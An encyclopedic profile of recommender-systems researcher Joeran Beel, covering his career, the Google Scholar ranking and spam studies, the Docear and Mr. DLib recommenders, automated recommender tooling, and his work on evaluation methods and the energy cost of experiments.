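# Joeran Beel: Recommender-Systems Researcher and Professor at the University of Siegen

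## Who is Joeran Beel, and what path led him to Siegen?

Joeran Beel is a German computer scientist who works on recommender systems, software that selects items, such as papers or films, that a user is likely to want. He has headed the Intelligent Systems Group at the University of Siegen since 2020. In March 2025 he announced, in *Joeran Beel Joins ACM Recommender Systems Steering Committee*, that he had joined the committee that oversees RecSys, the field's main conference, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has held every year since 2007. ACM RecSys' *Steering Committee* list includes him. He will chair RecSys 2027 in Hawaiʻi with Christine Bauer and Bamshad Mobasher. In *Announcing ACM RecSys 2027 in Hawaiʻi* (2025), he expected the conference to take place in late September. It is now scheduled for August 23–27 in Honolulu because, as he explained in *ACM RecSys Conference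 2027 officially announced*, the first venue rented its space to someone else before anyone had signed a contract.

On his page at the Intelligent Systems Group, Beel says he is a founding associate editor and the outreach editor of the journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*. He also lists an Outstanding Senior Program Committee Award from RecSys 2026 and best-paper awards from ICANN 2018, a conference on neural networks, and Perspectives 2021, a RecSys workshop. The publication index dblp, which lists him as *Jöran Beel*, has one paper of his at ICANN 2018, on implementing neural Turing machines (with Mark Collier), and one at Perspectives 2021, on how to evaluate recommender systems over time (with Teresa Scheidt). By his own count, Beel has more than 140 peer-reviewed papers with over 7,000 citations and an h-index of 42, meaning that 42 of his papers have at least 42 citations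 each.

### Recommending a paper, and testing the recommendation

Suppose a reader has saved three papers about how search engines rank scholarly articles. Content-based filtering recommends items whose content resembles what the user already has or likes. If words such as "ranking" and "citation" appear in all three papers, the software recommends a fourth that uses them too. Collaborative filtering recommends items liked by users with similar tastes, without needing to look at the text. The software looks for other readers who saved the same three papers, and if several of them also saved one on peer review, it recommends that one, even if the paper never mentions search engines. Beel explains the distinction in much the same way in Trinity College Dublin's *Recommender Systems*, using two viewers who rate the same films alike. Content-based filtering tends to offer more of the same, and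 collaborative filtering cannot recommend a paper that nobody has saved yet.

It is harder to tell whether the fourth paper was a good choice. In an offline evaluation, researchers test the recommender on stored data, without live users. They might hide one of the three saved papers, give the software the other two, and see whether it recommends the hidden one. This takes few resources, and anyone with the data can repeat it. But if the software recommends an excellent paper the reader had never seen, that counts as a miss.

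An online evaluation shows recommendations to live users and records what they do. A common measure is the click-through rate, the share of displayed recommendations that users click. If a reader sees ten recommendations and clicks one, the rate is 10%. A click does not prove that the recommended paper was useful, and the rate also depends on factors unrelated to the quality of the recommendations. In an interview for TechCentral.ie's *Focus on research* (2017), Beel said that the rate in his own systems fell strongly as more recommendations were displayed.

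### Lancaster, Magdeburg and Berkeley

By his own account, Beel began working as an inventor and entrepreneur while he was a student, with GSM-Schutzengel, an automatic emergency-call system for cars. He says the system won second prize in Jugend forscht, Germany's national youth science competition, earned recognition from Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, and was later sold. He also writes that people credit it as the origin of eCall, the European Union's emergency-call system, but does not name them.

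Beel earned an MSc in project management at Lancaster University in 2006 and a diploma in business information systems, equivalent to a master's degree, at the University of Magdeburg in 2007. From 2009 to 2015 he worked on a doctorate in computer science at Magdeburg under Andreas Nürnberger. Between 2009 and 2013 he also spent several periods at the University of California, Berkeley, in the groups of Jim Pitman and Erik Wilde. His dissertation was about recommending research papers to people based on their mind maps, which are diagrams that arrange ideas as branches. His early publications also include a series of studies with Bela Gipp, a fellow researcher at Magdeburg, on how Google Scholar ranks papers.

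### Working out Google Scholar's ranking

Google had disclosed little about how Google Scholar ranked articles, except that it weighed the full text, the author, the place of publication and the number of citations. In *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, Beel and Gipp (2009) studied the algorithm through its search results. They wrote a program that sent queries to Google Scholar and stored the position and citation count of every article returned, up to the limit of 1,000 per query. Twenty queries in October 2008 returned 19,612 articles, and those with more citations clearly tended to rank higher.

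They then tested other possible factors one at a time. Across ten result lists, 86% of the articles in the first ten places had the search term in their title, compared with 26% of those in the last ten. For the body text, they compared articles with equal citation counts, so that citations could not explain the order, and found no relationship between an article's rank and how often it used the search term. Among eleven papers on RFID (radio tags for identifying objects), the one that used the term most, 309 times, came last. They noted that this result is shaky, because every paper they checked had the term in its title and at least a dozen times in the text, and Google Scholar may not count occurrences beyond that point.

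Names also affected the ranking. A search for "white LED" returned a history of the Federalists first, because Google Scholar had recorded its author, Leonard Dupee White, as "LED White".

The samples were small, and the authors called the study a rough overview. A month later, Beel and Gipp collected far more data on citations for a second paper, *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*. They ran 1,050 queries twice, once on full texts and once on titles, and analyzed 1,364,757 results. In the full-text searches, articles with more than 1,000 citations made up 0.8% of all results but 16.7% of the first places, about twenty times their share of all results. Articles with no citations made up 23.3% of the results and 10.8% of the first places.

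Averaged over all queries, the link between citations and position looked almost perfect, but it was often weaker for individual queries. A search for "science" showed no pattern, and Beel and Gipp could not explain why. The queries may have been part of the problem, because a program had assembled them from a word list and produced phrases like "finish father". When Beel and Gipp tried realistic phrases such as "impact factor", the expected pattern appeared more often.

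Even with a larger sample, the method can only show which features go together with a high position. Highly cited papers may have other features that raised their position in Google Scholar, so the claim that citations weighed most is an inference, though a well-supported one for the average query. Beel and Gipp concluded from it that Google Scholar was better for finding standard literature than for finding papers that went against the mainstream. They also worried that papers at the top would get more readers, and therefore more citations, and so stay at the top.

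### Academic search engine optimization

If academic search engines consider the words in a title but not their synonyms, researchers can word their papers accordingly. In January 2010 Beel, Gipp and Wilde published guidelines for "academic search engine optimization" (ASEO), by which they meant writing, publishing and revising scholarly literature so that academic search engines can find and index it more easily.

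The ranking studies suggest most of what an author would do. The title should contain the words readers will search for. Other words readers might use for the same thing should appear somewhere in the text, since Google Scholar did not match synonyms. Labels in a figure should be real text, because Google Scholar did not read text inside pictures. A copy of the paper should be on the open web, where the search engine's crawler can reach it. In *Academic search engine spam and Google Scholar's resilience against it* (2010), Beel and Gipp remarked that their guidelines hardly differed from the advice the publisher SAGE gave its authors, which was to put the main phrase in the title and repeat three or four key phrases in the abstract without overdoing it.

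One reviewer objected that the work encouraged scientists to learn the ranking method and write for it, when the scientific community ought to reward technical quality. A commenter's first impression was that ASEO was "the stupidest idea I've ever heard." The authors replied that it was not a guide to cheating and that its purpose was to help search engines understand what a paper was about, which would make its content easier to access. But when Beel (2010) introduced the article in *Academic Search Engine Optimization*, a post on his group's site, he admitted that he and his co-authors were not entirely sure at what point the practice became harmful.

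Librarians have since taken up academic search engine optimization, along with the warning against overdoing it. The University of Bayreuth refers readers to the 2010 article in its *Academic Search Engine Optimization (ASEO)* guidance. Schilhan and Kaier teach the technique in training slides entitled *Academic Search Engine Optimization* and warn against "over-optimization". *Identification of Positioning Factors in Academic SEO (ASEO) through a Scoping Review* (Alcaraz-Martínez, 2024) starts from the definition that Beel and his co-authors gave. This supports the definition's standing, but the statement that Beel coined the term again comes from his own page.

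### The spam tests

Critics feared manipulation, so Beel and Gipp tried to manipulate Google Scholar. Over about a year, they planted altered and fake papers on the web to see what the search engine would accept.

Before submitting a genuine paper of their own to a conference, they added white words on the white page, more words in a layer behind the text, and a graphic containing tiny white writing. They did not tell the publisher, IEEE, which did not notice the additions. About two months after publication, Google Scholar had indexed the paper with the hidden words, so it could appear in searches for terms no reader would see in it.

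The pair also changed papers after publication. They added references to the bibliographies of existing articles, including some to works newer than the citing article, and Google Scholar counted every one. They also put a Viagra advertisement with a working link on the first page of the conference paper from the first test. Google Scholar grouped the altered file with the copies it had already indexed and, because it favored recent files, made it the main download.

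To create entirely fake papers, Beel and Gipp used SciGen, a program that generates nonsensical computer-science papers. They put six on the homepage of a nonexistent researcher, but Google Scholar did not index them at first. Then they uploaded one to Academia.edu, a social network for academics. Two months later, Google Scholar listed it and had also indexed the copy on the university's web space. They inferred that Google Scholar treated some sites as more reliable than others, and that once it accepted a paper from one of those sites, it would accept copies from anywhere. They also published fourteen fake papers with real references as a book through a print-on-demand publisher. Google Scholar indexed all fourteen, which added citations to around a hundred real articles.

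Some attempts failed. Google Scholar ignored keywords added to a PDF's metadata (the descriptive fields attached to the file) and did not pick up the files the authors had placed on Mendeley and ResearchGate. The work is best read as a proof of concept, as the authors described it. They showed that each trick could work on Google Scholar as it then was, but did not measure how often it would work or how many researchers were using it. The paper gives little attention to a drawback of the experiments, which changed the citation counts of real articles, including the authors' own, in an index that other people relied on.

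The tests support the critics only in part. They confirmed that the danger was real, but they don't show that the ASEO guidelines lead anyone to hide white text or invent a bibliography, and a determined cheat hardly needs the guidelines. No experiment on Google Scholar could settle the reviewer's separate complaint about writing for the ranking.

Beel and Gipp considered reasons not to be too worried about spam in academic search engines. Faking papers takes more work than faking web pages, the reward is unclear, and researchers, unlike ordinary spammers, risk their reputations. They thought journals might be more tempted. Two journals that had accepted their submissions had already asked them to add references to the journals' own papers, and they withdrew the submissions. They recommended that search engines ignore invisible text and count references only from the publisher's version where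 one exists, and that publishers forbid over-optimization. They advised care in using Google Scholar's citation counts to judge researchers until these changes were made.

### Industry, Tokyo, Dublin and Siegen

While still a doctoral student, Beel turned part of his research into a start-up in Magdeburg, which he ran from 2011 to 2013. The company was built around Docear, a program for managing academic literature that also recommended papers. Beel says more than 50,000 researchers used it. From 2015 to 2016 he was a product manager at HRS Holidays in Munich, responsible for content and the interfaces that let other software retrieve it.

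He returned to research in 2016 with eight months as a postdoctoral researcher in Akiko Aizawa's group at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. He was later a visiting professor at the institute from 2018 to 2022, alongside his jobs in Europe. In an undated project description for the institute, *Exploring (Non-) Reproducibility in Recommender-Systems Research*, Beel proposed to vary algorithms, settings and evaluation methods to find out why published results so often fail to hold up elsewhere.

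Later in 2016 he became an assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin and joined the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research center for digital content. There he kept developing Mr. DLib, which supplied recommendations to other organizations' websites. He was still thinking about the question from Tokyo in 2017. He told TechCentral.ie that year that he had built recommenders for several academic platforms and that a different algorithm had performed best on each, so nobody could know how a new method would perform on a platform without trying it there.

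That problem became the project that took him to Siegen. He wanted software that would choose the right algorithm automatically, so that companies without a team of specialists could have a good recommender. According to the University of Siegen's *Recommended by algorithms*, he applied from Dublin to a North Rhine-Westphalia state program that brings researchers back from abroad, and received €1.25 million over five years. He arrived in October 2020 and kept a visiting fellowship at Trinity until 2022.

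In October 2024 he spent a sabbatical at the National University of Singapore with Min-Yen Kan's research group, WING. According to WING's *Assessing the AI Scientist*, the group used the visit to install and test a system from the company Sakana AI that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results.

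## How did Docear and Mr. DLib recommend research papers, and what did they show?

Docear is a free, open-source program that lets researchers organize their literature in mind maps. A user draws a branch for each topic and attaches PDFs to it, and the comments and highlights from each PDF appear as smaller branches. Each topic, file or comment in the map is a node. In their 2011 paper *Docear*, Beel, Gipp and colleagues presented the program as an "academic literature suite" that would do for scientists what Microsoft Office does for office workers. They built it on two existing programs, Freeplane for the mind maps and JabRef for the references.

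Docear's predecessor, SciPlore MindMapping, had a very simple recommender. When a user selected a node, the program sent the node's text to Google Scholar and showed the first three results. According to *Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (Beel and Dinesh, 2017), one student did most of the work on this recommender in a few weeks, whereas Docear's took about 18 person-months over three years.

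### From a mind map to ten papers

Docear relied on content-based filtering because collaborative filtering needs users who have papers in common, and Docear's users had almost none. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps*, Beel (2015) counted 616,635 papers linked in users' mind maps. Only 224 of them appeared in the maps of two users, and three appeared in the maps of three users.

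*The Architecture and Datasets of Docear's Research Paper Recommender System* (Beel, Langer and colleagues, 2014) describes how the recommender worked. A crawler searched the web for academic PDFs, and other programs converted each file to plain text and extracted its title and references. One program took the largest text on the first page as the title, which was right about 70% of the time. Lucene, an open-source search engine, then indexed the text. The collection grew to about 1.8 million documents, some of which were not academic.

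Docear uploaded a user's changed mind maps to its server every five minutes. Software there split each map into nodes and built a user model, a list of terms or citations meant to represent what the user was working on.

Suppose a user's four latest nodes read "ranking", "ranking spam", "citation ranking" and "effect of citation". The software drops "of" as a stop word, a word too common to mean much. It counts "ranking" three times, "citation" twice, and "spam" and "effect" once each. A standard method called TF-IDF then raises the weight of terms that are rare in the collection:

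weight = count × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of papers in the collection and n is the number that contain the term. Suppose the collection has one million papers, with "ranking" in 10,000 of them, "citation" in 100,000, "spam" in 1,000 and "effect" in 500,000. With base-10 logarithms, "ranking" gets 3 × 2 = 6, "spam" 1 × 3 = 3, "citation" 2 × 1 = 2, and "effect" 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. If the user model has room for only three terms, it excludes "effect".

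Beel also introduced a variant, TF-IDuF, which counts the user's own mind maps instead of the papers in the collection. If this user has ten maps and "ranking" occurs in all of them, its weight falls to 3 × log(10/10) = 0. "Spam", which occurs in only one, gets 1 × log(10/1) = 1. The reasoning is that a word the user recently started using is a better sign of current interests, and that the user has probably already received recommendations for older words.

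The server sent the finished list to Lucene as a search query and picked ten papers at random from the top 50 results. Random selection made the recommendations less relevant on average but more varied, and it let the researchers compare how results from different ranks performed. Calculating a set took 52 seconds on average, so the server prepared each set in advance. Only about a fifth of the prepared recommendations reached a user.

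Docear showed the ten titles when the program started, once every five days, or whenever a user asked for them. When a user clicked a title, Docear's server recorded the click and then forwarded the user to the PDF on its original website.

### The doctoral experiments

Each time the server built a user model, it chose the method's settings at random. One version might use the terms in a user's two latest maps, while another might use the citations in the last 250 nodes. Between March 2013 and August 2014, Docear displayed 430,893 recommendations to 4,700 users, and Beel compared the click-through rates of the settings.

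| What Beel varied | Better setting | Click-through rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the nodes | Changed in the past 61–120 days | 7.72% | 3.81% for the current day only |
| Type of change | Nodes the user had moved | 7.40% | About 5% for created or edited nodes |
| Visibility | Visible nodes only | 7.61% | 6.00% for all nodes |
| Neighboring nodes | Siblings and children added | 6.18% | 4.84% without neighbors |
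| Terms in the user model | 26–50 | 8.81% | 4.84% for more than 500 |

He then combined the better settings into one algorithm. It took the 75 visible nodes that the user had most recently moved within the past 90 days, falling back on other recently changed nodes if there were too few. It added their neighbors, gave more weight to deeper nodes and to nodes with many siblings, weighted the terms with TF-IDuF and kept the 35 terms with the highest weights.

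This version reached a click-through rate of 7.20%, compared with 3.92% for the best baseline, which used all terms. MindMeister, another mind-mapping program, had used a method based only on the last node a user had changed, and this method reached 1.16%.

The gain over these baselines is large, but they were simple. Beel did not test his algorithm against published research-paper recommenders because he found most of them unsuited to mind maps and described in too little detail to rebuild. He also chose each setting separately, so he could have missed better combinations. Like the clicks, user ratings favored his algorithm, with 3.23 out of 5 against 2.53 for the best baseline, but too few people gave ratings for the difference to be statistically significant.

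A plain method that used only the titles of papers the user had cited reached 7.14%, practically the same as the elaborate algorithm based on mind maps. The two groups of users differed, and people with citations in their maps tended to click more anyway, so the figures do not show which source is better. Beel conceded that citations might be the more sensible source for Docear, but he argued for mind maps because most mind-mapping programs have no data on the papers their users cite.

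In 2014 the team released four datasets covering 9.4 million research articles and their citations, 52,202 mind maps, 8,059 users, and 308,146 recommendations with the clicks they received. To protect privacy, the team released only details about the mind maps, such as file sizes and dates.

### Stored data against live users

In 2013, Beel, Langer and colleagues published *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations*, which tested the same recommendation algorithms on stored data and on live users. The thesis contains a larger comparison that also includes user ratings. For the offline part, the software hid the paper each user had added last and generated 118,291 sets of recommendations. The online part used clicks. For the ratings, 379 users gave 903 sets one to five stars. Beel had also planned a study in which participants would read at least the abstracts before rating,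 but only one of the 248 people who read his invitation took part.

Offline and online tests gave similar results on some points, such as the benefit of removing stop words, but differed sharply on others. Docear occasionally recommended a list of works on academic writing to everyone, on the assumption that its users were researchers. The list scored close to zero offline, but users clicked 4.11% of these recommendations online. The offline test also rated term-based recommendations several times as effective as citation-based ones, while their live click-through rates under comparable conditions were 6.53% and 5.25%. Registered users clicked more often than anonymous ones, 5.32% against 3.86%, but the offline test scored recommendations for registered users about half as high as those for anonymous users.

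Beel's explanation is that an offline test treats the papers a researcher has already cited as the right answers. But researchers do not know all the relevant literature, journals limit the number of references, and people cite for reasons other than relevance. He considered the counterargument that citing a paper takes more thought than clicking on it, but replied that a recommendation is useless if nobody accepts it, however good it is. He concluded that offline tests of this kind are probably unsuitable for research-paper recommenders.

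Some reviewers also objected to evaluating recommendations by clicks, arguing that Docear showed only titles and that nobody can properly judge a paper by its title. Beel answered that click-through rates correlated well with ratings (r = 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This only partly answers the objection, because users gave the ratings during normal work and did not have to read the papers first.

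His own data also support the objection. Recommendations in first place had a click-through rate of 6.73%, against 4.37% in fifth place, although Docear had shuffled the order. Users clicked 9.14% of the recommendations they asked for and 3.67% of those the program showed unasked, yet they rated both about equally. They also clicked often on the works on academic writing but hardly ever went on to cite them. Beel thought it unfair to judge these works by citations, since people rarely cite a guide to writing even when it is useful.

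The offline scores also agreed better with ratings (0.55 to 0.67) than with clicks (0.28 to 0.48), so they look worse when judged against clicks. The comparison shows that an offline test can miss a method that users like. It is weaker evidence for abandoning such tests across the field, because all the data come from one program.

### What the survey found

Beel had looked for guidance in the literature before building his algorithm. The resulting survey, co-written with Gipp, Stefan Langer and Corinna Breitinger, appeared in the *International Journal on Digital Libraries* in 2015, according to Docear's *Research Activities* page. It is probably the survey that Beel's own page says has more than 1,300 citations. An earlier version covered 176 publications. The Intelligent Systems Group's *Research Paper Recommender System Evaluation* (2013) called the earlier version's results "quite frustrating"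 because the field had no agreed way to evaluate its systems.

The version in the thesis draws on 217 articles. Of the 70 approaches it reviews, 34 used content-based filtering, eleven used networks of papers and citations, and nine used collaborative filtering. About a fifth had no evaluation. Most of the others relied on offline tests, often against trivial baselines, and only 7% of the approaches were tested with real users in a working system. More than half of the user studies had fewer than 16 participants. Before testing, one group cut its data from 270,000 documents to 1,575 by leaving out everything with few ratings.

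Researchers paid little attention to practical matters. They provided information on running time for only 11% of the approaches, and 79% of the approaches relied on users to supply keywords, a text or a sample paper instead of inferring their interests automatically. Many descriptions were too sparse to rebuild the system from. The published results also conflicted. Beel and Dinesh point to experiments in which content-based filtering beat collaborative filtering, others in which it lost, and one in which the two did about equally well.

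### Mr. DLib as a service

Mr. DLib began at Berkeley as a "machine-readable digital library", introduced in 2011 to give other software access to scientific literature. Its developers later turned it into a recommender that other organizations could use, and Beel continued the work in Tokyo and Dublin. In *Mr. DLib* (2017), Beel, Aizawa and colleagues argued that few libraries and reference managers offered recommendations because recommenders were expensive and took expertise to build and maintain. Their service went live in September 2016. *Real World Evaluation of Approaches to Research Paper Recommendation* (2018) notes that Mr. DLib's architecture borrows from Docear's.

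The first partner was Sowiport, a German digital library for the social sciences. When a visitor opened an article, Sowiport sent the article's identification number to Mr. DLib. Mr. DLib returned a list of related articles, with titles, authors and links, in XML, a text format that software can read. Sowiport displayed the list beside the article and reported any clicks to Mr. DLib. The second partner, the reference manager JabRef, sent the article's title instead. If Mr. DLib did not have the article, it used the title as a search query.

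Beel, Collins and Aizawa wrote in *The Architecture of Mr. DLib's Scientific Recommender-System API* (2018) that a partner could connect to the service within a few hours. But Beel and Dinesh estimated that integrating it with JabRef took about five months of full-time work, partly because JabRef's developers had high standards for code and partly because Mr. DLib's own database needed changes.

The arrangement was clearly better for research than Docear, where the team had spent most of its time on the reference manager and on supporting its users. With Mr. DLib, the partners looked after their own products and the team could experiment on their traffic. The software chose a recommendation method at random for each request, with unequal odds. At Sowiport in the first months, content-based filtering supplied 90% of the recommendations, popular articles and a fixed list for typical academics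 supplied 4.9% each, and articles picked at random supplied 0.2% as a baseline. The software also varied details such as which words to compare and how many recommendations to return.

### Robots in the click data

*RARD* (Beel, Carevic and colleagues, 2017), the first dataset from this work, had a problem that emerged only later. It covers 57.4 million recommendations that Mr. DLib delivered to Sowiport between September 2016 and February 2017. Users apparently clicked 77,468 of them, or 0.135%. The click-through rate was 0.145% for content-based filtering and 0.12% for random articles, which would mean that choosing papers by content hardly mattered.

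The researchers knew that web crawlers, the programs search engines use to read websites, had triggered some of the requests, but they thought the click counts were mostly reliable because crawlers rarely run the code that recorded clicks. In February 2017, Sowiport began requesting recommendations in a way that ignored crawlers. Monthly volume fell from about 10 million recommendations to about 2 million, and in March the click-through rate of every approach except content-based filtering dropped to nearly zero. In *RARD II*, Beel, Smyth and Collins (2018) inferred that crawlers had been following the recommendation links along with all the other links on the page.

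This vindicates content-based filtering, but it makes the first dataset a poor basis for comparing algorithms. The second dataset, which includes the first and runs to September 2018, contains the 94 million recommendations cited on Beel's page. They received 113,954 clicks, a rate of 0.12%. About 61% of the recommendations date from the months when crawlers were triggering requests, and the drop in volume suggests that most of that 61% were never shown to a person.

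The later data are more informative. In October 2017, ordinary keywords achieved a rate of 0.16%. Two more elaborate ways of representing a text did worse, with 0.04% for key phrases and 0.05% for word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Speed also seemed to matter. The rate was 0.16% when content-based recommendations arrived within two seconds and 0.06% when they arrived after ten seconds.

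Mr. DLib also let outsiders test their algorithms on live JabRef users. From June 2017, CORE, a service that collects open-access papers, supplied 20% to 30% of the recommendations in JabRef. *Online Evaluations for Everyone* (2018) reports that the overall click-through rate fell from 0.76% in June to 0.34% in September, then to around 0.18% after the new version of JabRef left its test phase. The authors could only speculate about the reasons.

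All these rates are far below Docear's. Beel and colleagues attributed the gap to Docear tailoring its recommendations to each user and showing them prominently, while Mr. DLib gave everyone the same kind of related-article list in an unobtrusive place. They also acknowledged that a user who does not click may not have noticed the recommendation.

### Darwin & Goliath, and what became of the systems

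Beel later founded or co-founded a commercial recommendation service, Darwin & Goliath. He says on his Intelligent Systems Group page that it served millions of recommendations a day to paying customers, but he does not name the customers or give results. Docear had struggled to earn money directly from researchers. Over two years, 33 people donated a total of $434, according to the group's blog.

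Docear, Mr. DLib and Darwin & Goliath all appear to be inactive now, and Beel's page describes them only in the past tense. Docear's recommender was offline by 2017 because the team was concentrating on Mr. DLib. Sowiport shut down its search function in December 2017, and clicks there fell to almost nothing. The team rebuilt Mr. DLib with 120 million items instead of 24 million and saw click-through rates of around 0.7%. Beel and his co-authors were still using Docear's data in 2024, in a study of how researchers should choose datasets.

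## What has he found about automating and testing recommender systems?

In Dublin, Beel had run into what computer scientists call the algorithm selection problem. No algorithm is best on every dataset, so a developer has to choose one. Most algorithms also have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must choose before training. For example, an algorithm that compares a user with similar users has a hyperparameter for how many similar users to compare.

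Software can learn to make these choices. In meta-learning, a program uses records of how algorithms performed on earlier data to predict which will do best on new data. Beel and his colleagues published work on this in 2018 and 2019. A more direct method is to try many algorithms and settings on the data at hand and keep the best combination. AutoML libraries do this for machine learning in general, and AutoRecSys applies the idea to recommender systems. (His prize-winning 2018 paper on neural Turing machines, neural networks that can read from and write to their own memory, belongs to a separate line of work.)

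### Auto-Surprise and LensKit-Auto

In *Auto-Surprise* (2020), Anand and Beel introduced what they called the first recommender library to fully automate choosing and configuring algorithms. It builds on Surprise, an open-source collection of algorithms that predict ratings. Auto-Surprise tries several combinations of algorithm and hyperparameters, then splits the results into a better and a worse group. It estimates which settings are typical of each group and tries a combination that is likely in the better group and unlikely in the worse one. It repeats this until it reaches its limit. This search method is called TPE, after the Parzen estimators that model the two groups.

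The Siegen group followed with LensKit-Auto, which does a similar job for the LensKit library. They first showed it at RecSys 2023 and have since added TPE. The group's newer library, OmniRec, is meant to make experiments easier to reproduce and to help different recommender tools work together. Philipp Meister presented it in Delft at ECIR 2026, a conference on information retrieval. *OmniRec 1.0.0* announced the first major version, which keeps better records of where results come from and offers more flexible hyperparameter search.

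### Sixty algorithms with default settings

To see how well a beginner would do with tools like these, Vente and Beel (2024), in *The Potential of AutoML for Recommender Systems*, compared 60 algorithms from 15 libraries on 14 datasets of ratings. The algorithms included seven AutoML tools, Auto-Surprise, 23 recommender algorithms, 28 general machine-learning algorithms and a baseline that always predicted the average rating. Each algorithm learned from 75% of the ratings and predicted the rest. The 840 runs took 25 days.

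An AutoML library was best on six datasets, though not always the same one. Auto-Surprise was best on five and standard recommender libraries on three. Auto-Surprise also had the best average rank, 3.6, ahead of the AutoML tool FLAML at 7.1. On average, the baseline beat 27% of the algorithms, and a user who picked an algorithm at random would have got no result, or one worse than the baseline, about 34% of the time.

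Vente and Beel left all hyperparameters at their defaults because they assumed a beginner would do the same. This is a reasonable test of what a beginner would get, but not of which algorithms are best. The automated libraries had up to four hours to tune themselves on each dataset, while most of the others ran untuned. An expert might have tuned those to perform as well. The AutoML tools could also use extra information about users and items that the recommender algorithms ignored.

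The count of wins also gives every dataset equal weight, although the smallest, on Amazon appliances, had only 190 ratings, about 48 of which decided the winner. The comparison covered only rating prediction, which most researchers had moved away from by then. Vente, Wegmeth and colleagues read the full papers from RecSys 2023 for *From Clicks to Carbon* (2024) and found that 94% dealt with ranking, which means choosing a short list of items for each user.

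### Which datasets to test on

The same papers used about three datasets each, so a new algorithm can look good or bad depending on which three its inventors pick. Beel and his colleagues proposed the Algorithm Performance Space as a way to choose. Each algorithm is one dimension of the space and each dataset is one point, whose coordinates are the algorithms' scores on it. With *n* algorithms, the position of dataset *d* is:

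(score of algorithm 1 on *d*, score of algorithm 2 on *d*, …, score of algorithm *n* on *d*)

Suppose there are only two algorithms and three datasets:

| Dataset | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Books | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The points for films and books are 0.02 apart, while those for films and music are 0.28 apart. A researcher who tests on films and books will find that A is better on both, but the second test adds little information. Testing on films and music would show that the better algorithm depends on the data.

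In 2024 Beel and his co-authors built a real space from 29 algorithms and 95 datasets. Most of the Amazon datasets, which cover different product categories, lay close together. They were also the most popular datasets at RecSys 2023, where 15 of the 47 full papers used Amazon data. Good results on Amazon's books, toys and electronics datasets may therefore come from three very similar tests.

*APS Explorer* (2025) describes a web tool for browsing the space, which now includes 96 datasets. The tool reduces the 29 dimensions to a two-dimensional map, which loses some information, so datasets that look close on the map may be further apart in the full space. The algorithms again ran with default hyperparameters, so a dataset's position partly reflects how well the defaults suit it. The approach has since led to a recommender for datasets, described in *FINALLY* (2026). That paper treats performance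 as a complement to descriptions of a dataset's subject and size, because datasets with similar descriptions can produce different results, and vice versa.

### When a correct score misleads

Recommender researchers most often report a score called nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). According to *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025), it measures how close the relevant items are to the top of the list, from 0 for a poor list to 1 for a perfect one. If only one film is relevant, the list scores 1 with that film in first place, 0.63 with it in second and 0.5 with it in third.

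The score depends on many choices besides the algorithm. Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers need to understand the effect of every choice in an experiment if the result is to represent what they tested. One such choice is the random seed, a number that determines how the software shuffles the data before dividing it into training and test sets. Changing the seed can change which algorithm scores best. The score also depends on the period it covers, and in their award-winning 2021 paper, Teresa Scheidt and Beel had proposed reporting scores for successive periods instead of one number for the whole dataset.

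Beel made the general case in *Your nDCG Score May Be Correct. But the Conclusion?*, a paper for a workshop in Minneapolis in September 2026, which the Intelligent Systems Group posted on its site. Researchers often report one selected score per algorithm. That score may be correct for the conditions they chose, but it does not tell readers what would have happened under others. In a proposal for student theses, the Intelligent Systems Group illustrates the problem with invented nDCG scores for two algorithms, each tested under many settings, seeds and divisions of the data:

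| Algorithm | Best | Median | 10th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.805 | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.785 |
| B | 0.810 | 0.710 | 0.540 | 0.410 |

If a paper gave only the best scores, B would rank first, although A is clearly the safer choice for a real system. The group suggests reporting the gap between the best score and the median, which is 0.007 for A and 0.100 for B. It also warns that the best score tends to rise with the number of settings a researcher tries, so a method may win only because its inventors tuned it more thoroughly than its rivals.

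Runs with similar scores can also recommend different items. In another of the group's examples, two runs of one algorithm score 0.810 and 0.808 but recommend no films in common. The group does not treat stability as good in itself, since an algorithm that always recommends the most popular items is very stable but not very useful.

The examples show that a correct score can support a wrong conclusion, but their numbers are invented, so they don't show how often this happens in published research. Stable results could also mislead. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) checked whether ordinary offline tests, which use sparse data, rank algorithms in the same order as tests on much more complete user feedback. Agreement depended on the dataset and on which of the more complete tests they used for comparison,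 and no offline design was best throughout. An algorithm could therefore win under every seed and setting and still not be the one users prefer, which fits what Beel had seen when he compared offline and online tests at Docear.

### The carbon cost of a paper

Testing under more conditions takes more electricity, and Beel's group has tried to measure how much. Vente and colleagues studied all 79 full papers from RecSys 2013 and 2023 to determine the typical experiment in each year. They then ran 23 algorithms on 13 datasets and used smart plugs to record the electricity use of each whole computer, including its cooling, every half second. The group also released EMERS, a program that lets other researchers take such measurements.

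From these measurements they estimated that a typical deep-learning paper, one based on large neural networks, causes 3,297 kg of CO2 equivalents. The extended version by Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025), *Green Recommender Systems*, lowers the figure to 2,909 kg, although its introduction still gives the old one. The average in the new version covers 19 algorithms instead of 16, and the energy per run is lower. The rest of the calculation is the same:

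| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm on one dataset | 0.51 kWh | 0.45 kWh |
| 7 algorithms × 3 datasets × 16 settings | 171 kWh | 151 kWh |
| × 40 for test runs, errors and repeats | 6,854 kWh | 6,048 kWh |
| × 481 g of CO2 equivalents per kWh | 3,297 kg | 2,909 kg |

The factor of 40 is by far the weakest part of the estimate. It is the median of estimates from developers of three recommender libraries and other practitioners, which ranged from 5 to 300. With everything else unchanged, a factor of 5 would give about 360 kg per paper, and a factor of 300 would give almost 22,000 kg. The last step assumes the world's average emissions from electricity. In Sweden, where the researchers ran their experiments, emissions for the same paper would be about 270 kg.

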